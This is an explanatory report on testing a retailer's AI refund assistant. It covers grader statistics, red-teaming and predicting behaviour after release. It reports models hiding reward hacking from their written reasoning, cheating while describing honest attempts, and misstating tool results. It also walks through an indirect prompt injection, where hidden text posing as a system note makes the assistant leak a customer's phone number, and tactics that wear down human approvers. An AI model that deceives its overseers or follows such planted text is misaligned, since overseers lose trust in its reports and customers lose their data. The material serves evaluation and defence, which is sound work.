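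Reviewers also raise false alarms. In a third batch, the review produced 147 suspected issues. A second pass, which tried to refute each one, confirmed 85.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose the refund assistant behaves badly in 0.1% of runs. Its grader catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, which sounds excellent. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

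| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are real, or about 8%. False alarms outnumber real failures among the flags because good runs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. If the assistant failed in 10% of runs, 91% of the same grader's flags would be right. A supplier who measures a grader on a collection full of failures will therefore get a much higher figure than the same grader would achieve where failures are rare.

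The grader is still worth having because, at three minutes a run, a person would need about 54 hours to read the flagged runs, compared with 5,000 hours to read every run. But the reader has to stay alert through eleven false alarms for every real fault. The ten missed runs are harder to find, since a person who read 1,000 of the unflagged runs at random would have about a 10% chance of coming across even one.

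Nor does the share of flagged runs give the failure rate, since 1.1% is eleven times too high. A standard correction, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, subtracts the false alarms:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

This works in theory, but the result is very sensitive to the grader's false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 1.1%, the formula would give a failure rate below zero. For a fault this rare, the retailer would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which takes tens of thousands of good runs with reliable labels. Where a gate flags nothing, as in Singapore, no correction can recover the true failure rate.

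The retailer should therefore prefer a fixed rule for the worst faults. A program that compares the times of the address check and the payment raises hardly any false alarms, no matter how rare the fault is.

### What written reasoning adds and how it misleads

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can use it to distinguish runs that otherwise look the same. Suppose the assistant skips the address check in two runs. In one, it misread the policy, which clearer instructions may fix. In the other, it wrote that the check takes time and nobody will notice if it's skipped, which is a much worse sign.

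In *CoT Monitoring* (the initials stand for "chain of thought"), OpenAI measured how useful a model's written reasoning can be by having GPT-4o read what a more advanced model wrote during its training. GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, and the advanced model often stated its plan to cheat plainly. The paper does not establish whether such reasoning is complete.

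A model's written reasoning can become an incomplete record of what the model did. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, as well as by not taking them.

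Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. A tester who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving.

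The run was small and was not part of any released model. There is still good evidence that the penalty was responsible, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading even when training doesn't penalise honest reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with openly available models. Some training runs included a KL penalty, a common way to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. The models from those runs learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

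An admission in the reasoning is thus strong evidence of a fault, but reasoning that mentions no fault is only weak evidence that the run went well. The retailer could have its grader judge the tool calls and records first, without seeing the reasoning, so that it can't be persuaded to excuse a payment made before the address check. The grader could then search the reasoning for faults that the actions did not reveal.

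### What a clean test proves

Suppose the retailer runs the assistant on 300 different requests and finds no wrongful refund. The failure rate may be zero, or the assistant may have been lucky. If it fails at rate p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to find the highest p at which such luck would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

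With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. In the weeks after Christmas, when the shop might receive 2,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 wrongful refunds daily. The 1% is the worst rate the test hasn't ruled out, not a forecast. With 30 clean runs the upper bound is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The rule has a long history in medicine. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications or who had not yet had a disaster of their own. The rule holds for samples of more than about 30.

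The retailer can also use the rule to work out how many runs a test needs. If it can tolerate one wrongful refund a day across 2,000 requests, or 0.05%, it needs 6,000 clean runs. Anthropic tells developers that 20 to 50 tasks are a great start, but that advice is for early development, when each change has effects large enough to show up in a small test. After 50 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 6%, which is too high to give the assistant access to money.

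One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the retailer then rewords the instructions and repeats only the failed case, it can't claim 300 clean runs, because the other 299 tested the old version.

The detection method matters as much as the number of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harms when it reports none. If the retailer's grader catches a share c of the failures, a test of n runs with no flags gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/(c × n). With 300 runs and a grader that catches 90% of failures, the bound is 1.1%. With a grader that catches 22%, as the ordering agent's gate did in its better batch, the bound is 4.5%, or about 90 wrongful refunds a day.

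Testers often have relevant knowledge before they start, which the rule ignores. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, favour a Bayesian calculation that combines this knowledge with the new results. If the retailer treats its experience with a nearly identical version as worth 1,000 clean runs, 300 more lower the bound to 3/1,300, or 0.23%. The weak point is the judgement that the versions are nearly identical, because an organisation that wants to launch has a strong incentive to overstate the similarity.

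### When 300 runs are not 300 runs

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the rule needs independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Agent tests easily break these conditions.

Repeating the same case is the most common way to overstate how much a test covers. Suppose a retailer tests an email assistant with 300 runs, made up of ten customer emails repeated 30 times each. The assistant always mishandles 5% of the kinds of email that customers send and handles the rest correctly. There is a 60% chance (0.95 to the power 10) that none of the ten emails is of a kind it mishandles. In that case all 300 runs will be clean, and the retailer will report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 5%. The 290 repeats show only that the assistant is consistent on those ten emails.

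Test runs should be independent, but data left over from earlier runs can affect later ones. Anthropic noticed that Claude did unfairly well on some internal tests because it had read the saved history of previous attempts. Many runs can also fail together if the test machine is short of memory, so one problem looks like dozens of separate ones.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so a sample of ordinary mail gives no bound for fraud attempts. It is also much weaker for uncommon kinds of request. If disputes over whether a kettle broke or wore out make up a tenth of the mail, a representative sample of 300 contains only about 30 of them, so the bound for disputes alone is 10%.

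A model update, new instructions or a different season changes the probability of failure, so earlier test results become less reliable. The total also means little if a tester decides, after seeing the results, that three failures were the sandbox's fault and excludes them. The retailer should decide before testing which errors it will exclude, and publish the count with and without them.

### One success, or success every time

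Developers report repeated tests in different ways, and the figures can differ enormously. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability s on each independent try, then over k tries:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^k, which developers write as pass@k
- the chance of success every time is s^k, written pass^k
- the chance of at least one failure is 1 − s^k, or 1 − (1 − p)^k if p is the failure rate

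For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time:

| Tries | At least one success | Success every time | At least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 81% | 19% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 66% | 34% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 36% | 64% |

Measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds is reasonable for a programmer who asks for eight versions of a piece of code and keeps one that works. But a customer gets only one reply to a complaint, so the retailer needs every attempt to succeed. If a tool fails on 0.1% of requests, it has an 86% chance of failing at least once in a day with 2,000 requests.

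However, multiplying an average in this way can mislead. Suppose the assistant scores 95% over 100 different emails. If each email goes well in 95% of runs, only about 66 of the 100 will go well eight times in a row. But if the assistant handles 95 emails correctly every time and always fails the other five, 95 will go well eight times in a row. Testers can't tell these two cases apart by running each email once, yet they need different fixes. Five emails that always fail are easy to reproduce and study, while occasional failures spread across all the emails are much harder to catch before release.

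*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

To estimate how often a model would answer a question correctly four times out of four, the testers counted the 15 ways to choose four of its six answers. If five of the six answers are right, only 5 of the 15 choices contain no error, so the question scores 33%. Raising 5/6 to the power 4 would have given 48%, but that method overestimates on average when the sample is small.

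The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in all, they succeeded for 86% of families on average. Consistency also separates models that otherwise look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

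The 86% is higher than it would have been if errors had fallen at random. In that case, an accuracy of 97% would have produced 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. Instead, errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

But when one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A retailer that tests each kind of complaint in only one wording could miss such a fault, however often it repeats the run.

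These percentages do not carry over to refunds, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models had no tools. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged about 3% as possibly right, but Kelly and colleagues report no similar review of the answers marked right.

The retailer can still borrow the design, splitting its testing between breadth and repetition. Running 6,000 different, representative emails once each would measure the failure rate. Testing another 100 emails, each in four wordings with four tries per wording, would add 1,600 runs and show where the assistant is inconsistent. Staff should read every near miss and a random sample of the passes, and closely examine any case that fails every time. Anthropic has found that when the strongest models never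 pass a task, the cause is more often a broken test than a weak agent.

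## What does an internal red team do, and what does it find?

A retailer can test its refund assistant on 6,000 representative emails and still not know how it would respond to one that a fraudster spent a week composing. An internal red team tries to find emails like that. Because its members look for failures instead of sampling ordinary requests, the share of their attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often the assistant would fail in ordinary use.

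### An exercise on the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer gives the job to three people for two weeks: a clerk who knows the tricks customers already try, a developer who did not build the assistant, and an IT security specialist. They work in the mock shop and start by listing the people the assistant could harm.

| Who suffers | What happens | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | The assistant pays refunds that the shop does not owe | A dishonest customer |
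| Another customer | The assistant gives a stranger their phone number or order history | Someone who knows an order number |
| An honest customer | The assistant refuses a valid claim or promises money the shop won't pay | Nobody; the customer just writes unclearly |
| A clerk | A misleading case summary leads the clerk to approve a fraud | A dishonest customer |

The team then agrees on the scope and the rules of engagement with the manager who will decide about the rollout. Testers may write as customers, attach photographs and plant text in old order comments, but they may not attack the payment company or the lab that runs the model. If anything gets out of the sandbox, they stop and call a named person. The team also settles what counts as a successful attack, such as a wrongful payment in the log or a customer's phone number in an email to a stranger.

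They probe by hand first, because a person can follow up on an odd reply.

| Type of attack | What the tester tries |
|---|---|
| False authority | Claims to be a manager or a clerk |
| Instructions hidden in data | Puts text addressed to the assistant in an email, photograph or order comment |
| Splitting | Spreads a large claim over several orders, each below the $100 limit |
| Gradual escalation | Makes a series of requests, none of which would worry a reviewer |
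| Reconnaissance | Asks the assistant which tools and limits it has |
| Overload | Causes so many approval requests that the clerks stop reading them |

One tester plays a stranger who has found order number 5127 on a discarded parcel label and wants the buyer's phone number. Asking openly doesn't work because the stranger's address doesn't match the one on the order. The tester then writes a normal complaint about a cracked lid and adds text meant for the assistant, in type too small for a clerk to notice. The text is a fake note from the order system, falsely stating that a clerk has confirmed the sender's identity.

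Specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive inside material the agent has to read. It can work because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one long text, with no reliable barrier between them. The assistant ignores the passage in the first three runs, but in the fourth it sends the stranger the order details, including the phone number. A search of the outgoing mail finds the leak.

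The team now automates the attack. A second model rewrites the passage in 50 ways, and a program runs each version 20 times. The number leaks in 84 of the 1,000 runs. Four versions, all imitating the order system, account for 71 of the leaks, so the team records one main weakness instead of 84 findings.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The refund assistant, with the versions of its model and instructions |
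| Actor | A stranger who knows an order number |
| Procedure | The exact email and the steps to repeat the attack, in a restricted file |
| Weakness | The model mistakes part of an email for a note from the order system; the look-up tool returns phone numbers that refunds don't require |
| Impact | A stranger obtains a customer's phone number |

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) use similar headings in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of their work at Microsoft. The retailer's team adds a rating, which for the leak is severe. The attack failed in more than nine runs out of ten, but it takes little skill, and nobody can take back a phone number once a stranger has it.

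Telling the assistant to ignore instructions in emails would probably make the attack succeed less often but not stop it. The developers instead remove phone numbers from the order look-up and program the mail tool to send information about an order only to the email address on that order. Messages from other addresses go to a clerk.

The team tests again with the saved attacks, with new attacks designed to get around the fix, and with ordinary emails. The saved attacks all fail. Honest customers who have changed their email address now have to wait for a clerk, which the retailer accepts. But the new attacks expose another weakness. When the assistant passes a case on, its summary sometimes repeats the false claim that somebody has confirmed the sender's identity, and a busy clerk might believe it. The developers therefore have ordinary code write that part of the summary from the log, and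 the team begins another round of testing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* describes a tool called RAMPART that turns red-team findings into tests a company can rerun as its systems change.

### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including both models and complete applications such as the company's copilots. For each operation, it asked what the system could do and where people would use it, picked the harms that mattered most, and worked backwards to how someone could cause them. This spares the team pointless tests, such as giving encoded instructions to a small model that cannot read encoded text.

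Simple methods often worked as well as sophisticated ones. Much academic research uses a model's internal numbers to calculate an input that will make it misbehave, but real attackers rarely have or need access to those numbers. One model that could read images usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when testers put the same request in a picture.

Testing only the model's answers would have missed some of the flaws, including some that had little to do with AI. A video-processing application relied on an outdated component, and a specially made video file could have given an attacker access to the company's internal resources. The product team updated the component and cut it off from the network. In another operation, testers used requests in a less common language to discover an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions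 that made the model write a script to run those functions, and the script extracted private user data.

Red teamers at Microsoft also pose as users who mean no harm. They wrote to a chatbot as users in distress, and they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's sex. They generated 50 images for each request and labelled them by hand to look for stereotypes. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user gets it by accident than when an attacker works to get it, yet most research assumes an attacker.

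The team uses its own software, PyRIT, to generate variations, run attacks and score the replies. The team still relies on people to set priorities and invent new kinds of attack, and on specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine. It distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarks, which compare models on fixed questions about already defined harms.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report success rates or how many flaws they found, and they describe a repair in only one of their five case studies. Their account is good evidence that these failures occur in commercial products, but it does not show how common they are or how many Microsoft fixed. The red team only identifies risks, which the product teams are responsible for dealing with.

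The paper's last lesson is that this work never ends. According to a theoretical result it cites, if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. Defenders can therefore only try to make an attack cost more than it is worth, by repeatedly attacking the system themselves and fixing the weaknesses they find. The retailer's $100 limit helps by reducing what an attack is worth.

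By June 2026 the team had spent another year attacking agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the weakness testers exploited most consistently was human approval. They wore reviewers down with too many requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several cases, a message from outside led to serious results such as data theft, even though nobody had done anything beyond starting the agent. In many of the most damaging attacks, testers began by learning the agent's tools and limits, often just by asking.

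Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words such as "high" and "very high", but the finding should still worry a retailer that relies on its clerks to catch the assistant's mistakes. Microsoft recommends basing approval requests on the tool calls themselves, because an agent influenced by an attacker may describe its actions misleadingly.

### When attackers adapt or try again

In January 2025 the US government published tests of indirect prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, describes experiments on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task but comes across data containing instructions to do something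 harmful.

The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AISI used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this particular model, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model, an increase due entirely to the testers' effort. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

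Repeated attempts also make attacks more likely to succeed. On five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. It would have risen to nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, but some attacks failed nearly every time, while others usually worked at once. The average also combined tasks of very different severity. One task was to send an innocuous email to a stranger, and another was to steal a user's files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

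Later models resist much better, but their results show the same pattern. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Anthropic gave figures for newer models in September.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five harmful tasks | 57% | 80% over 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% over 200 |
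| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% over 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% over 15 |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not measure how much the models improved. Even with safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, but in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. A buyer therefore needs results for the kind of work the agent will do.

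The Gray Swan benchmark, run by the security company of the same name, consists of 1,804 attacks from public competitions. In the part where agents use tools, which is closest to the refund assistant's work, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, even with 15 attempts. Models from other developers did worse on the full benchmark, with attacks against them mostly succeeding 24% to 53% of the time over 15 attempts.

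These figures are encouraging, but the result for Fable 5.1 only shows how well it resists attacks that people developed against other models. Anthropic leaves out models that were targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to them tend to make them do worse on the benchmark. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how much can change when attackers concentrate on one model. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks based on what the model does.

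### Why a success rate is not a rate of harm

The harm an attack causes depends on how often people try it, as well as how often it works. Suppose an attack works in 5% of attempts and the retailer receives 2,000 emails a day. If two of those emails contain the attack, it will work about once every ten days. If a fraudster publishes the trick and 200 emails contain it, it will work about ten times a day.

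The percentage also depends on what testers count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5% of attempts, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

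In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. An attack that moved money but left a clue for the user would count as a failure. This is a sensible way to study concealment, but a retailer would want to count both kinds of attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how research papers define harmfulness and how the differences affect their results. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many claims that one system is safer than another are based on mismatched or poor measurements.

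Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them. One participant supplied all 63 attacks in the most versatile group. These attacks presented the situation to the agent as a simulation with its own controls, and they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

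The rate at which attacks succeed against a model can still help a buyer choose. Attacks that had defeated Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had defeated one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can inform users about the risks of models they might adopt.

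### Why finding nothing proves little

A red team may fail because the product is secure, or because the team lacked time, skill or imagination. In the competition, participants kept finding successful attacks on every model at a roughly constant rate, with no sign of running out.

A good result can change quickly, as it did for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on the model succeeded 2.0% of the time over 15 attempts. By September, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun to include cases in which its filters pass a request to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole rise.

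The rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on the failure rate from the 129 clean scenarios, but the rule does not hold against attackers, because they choose the cases that work. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates gaps in the evidence that more data can close from those it cannot. Running the retailer's 50 hidden passages another 10,000 times would not test for a type of attack that nobody on the team has imagined.

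The retailer's report should therefore describe the search as well as its result. The manager learns far more from "In two weeks, three people with full access found no way to obtain a phone number, but they did not test photographs" than from "no critical findings".

### Employees, outsiders and automated attackers

| | Internal team | Outside testers | Automated tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Instructions, code and logs | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the operator connects |
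| Independence | Weak, since testers and developers share managers | Stronger, though the company often pays | Depends on who runs the tool and reports the results |
| Expertise | The product and its customers | Specialist skills and unfamiliar ideas | Many variations, often on known ideas |
| Cost | Salaries and time away from other work | Fees or prizes, and work to provide access | Low per attack, but people must check the results |

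An internal team can start with knowledge that an outsider would have to extract from the agent. Outsiders' access varies, and companies can reduce it. Anthropic lets some outside evaluators test versions of its models that have had no safety training, but as its models become more capable, it has begun to require outside tests to run with its blocking filters on.

Even a large company lacks some kinds of expertise. Microsoft is building a network of outside specialists to help its red team in niche areas, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

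Competitions buy a lot of outside effort for little money. The one with 464 participants had a prize fund of $40,000, which is less than $5 per successful attack, not counting the cost of the platform, the models and the staff. Prizes have since grown. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a fund of $300,000. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest against agents in the form companies deploy. A mid-sized retailer is unlikely to attract hundreds of attackers to its own assistant, but it can choose a model already tested in such a contest and focus its own testing on the parts unique to its product.

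Automated attackers have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to find weaknesses in the company's other models. OpenAI built it because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up and the usual tests were no longer adequate for its latest models. Companies that build their own agents can also get automated attackers, such as Microsoft's "AI Red Teaming Agent" (2025), which is based on PyRIT and can attack both models and complete agents.

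Many successful automated attacks may come from only a few ideas, as with the retailer's 84 leaks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more of these attacks left them easier to hijack. A retailer should therefore ask the supplier of an automated red-team tool how many different weaknesses it found, and have a person group the results.

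### What red teamers say about their work

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did or studied red-teaming of generative AI. Eleven said red-teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a serious problem at that point is expensive and delays the launch, so managers have a reason not to want one found.

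One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another said that while testing weather-prediction software, the team managed to pause the sensors that supplied it. Managers angrily ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to repair the flaw. Both testers worked for outside contractors, so hiring outsiders does not by itself make a test independent.

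Other teams had very narrow tasks. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would use them. A red teamer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would pursue the least compliant. One researcher said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for flaws related to that training and become less creative.

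Many of the teams had little power. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testers who had to look at violent or pornographic material usually received no psychological support from their employers. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to provide such support and let testers step away when they need to.

Eleven interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. These opinions predate GPT-Red and other recent tools.

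Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and personal contacts. More than half had less than a year's experience, and most worked on harmful content rather than on agents with access to payments. The interviews therefore cannot show how common these pressures are. But the pressure from testing late does not depend on being in China or working on harmful content. The retailer would also face it if it began its two-week exercise two weeks before the Christmas sales.

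### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent exercises and the research literature and found no clear public account of what red-teaming involves or what role it should play in regulation. A company can say it has red-teamed a product after anything from an afternoon of testing by three interns to months of work by specialists. Feffer and Sinha argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

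The criticism is more about what companies tell the public than about what testers do. Feffer and Sinha accept that red-teaming may work well inside firms. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are practitioners, acknowledge the scepticism about their field and reject the idea that technical work alone can guarantee safety.

Companies have also published more specific results since 2024. Anthropic now reports attack success rates by type of task and number of attempts, and government institutes have helped design public competitions. But VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclosed about prompt injection in mid-2026 and found that they tested and reported different things, which makes quick comparisons unreliable.

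Vague definitions also make it hard to settle disputes after release. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have got around its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak and pointed to its extensive red-teaming. That testing cannot settle the dispute, because an outsider may have found a weakness that the red team missed. The two sides would need to have agreed on a definition of a jailbreak before the launch.

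Feffer and Sinha propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. A retailer whose supplier says that its agent "has undergone extensive red-teaming" can first ask a few questions of its own: who attacked the agent, for how long and with what access, what they found, and what the supplier changed as a result. If the supplier can't name any changes, either the testers found nothing or nobody acted on their findings.

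## How well do test results predict behaviour after release?

To find out whether its tests predict an AI tool's behaviour, an organisation has to write down a forecast, release the tool and count what happens. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues had the model answer messages from old ChatGPT conversations and used the answers to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. They then compared the forecasts with real use.

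### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
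4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader for each kind and counts. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain hateful content, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two counts.

The forecast therefore predicts what the graders will find. If a grader misses half of the cases both before and after release, the forecast can look perfectly accurate even though the true rate is twice the predicted one.

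The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The team excluded business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary text chats.

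Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content and harm to vulnerable users, such as hate, advice on self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly cover misleading conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a tool call. For these nine, the graders also read the model's written reasoning.

### When the team fixed its predictions

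The team filed its first forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April. The conversations it wanted to predict had already taken place by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. For the earlier models, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

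Williams and colleagues found two errors in their analysis after they had seen the results. One had made a rival method look worse than it was, and the other was a mistyped figure that favoured the simulation. They corrected both, which weakened the case for their method, and published the results from before and after the corrections.

### Large changes and small ones

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI usually answers it with Challenging Prompts, a collection of real user messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The collection covers nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases gave 27 cases for comparing it with the simulation.

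| Real change after release | Cases | Simulation predicted the direction | Challenging Prompts predicted the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation and Challenging Prompts disagreed on five large changes, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so that test could not detect a change. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

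Forecasting the actual rate is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Old model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
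| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and acts as if it had searched for information. The forecast was for a fall in the rate of this behaviour, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, whereas an assumption of no change would have missed a threefold rise.

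Assuming no change is nevertheless a strong competitor, because successive models behave alike in many ways. To compare the two, the team gave each forecast a penalty. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p and graders find it in K of N real replies, then

penalty = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is smallest when the predicted rate equals the real rate. The simulation had a smaller penalty than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger. The team then tried every way of swapping the two methods' penalties within categories. In 66% of these combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it had in the actual results (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it did better overall.

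A few common behaviours largely decided that result. The simulation's gain on invented tool results almost exactly offset its loss on untrue statements, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

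The simulation came closer to the real rate than Challenging Prompts did in six of the nine categories they share. The p-value of 0.047 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team calculated it after correcting the errors and warns against treating it as confirmation.

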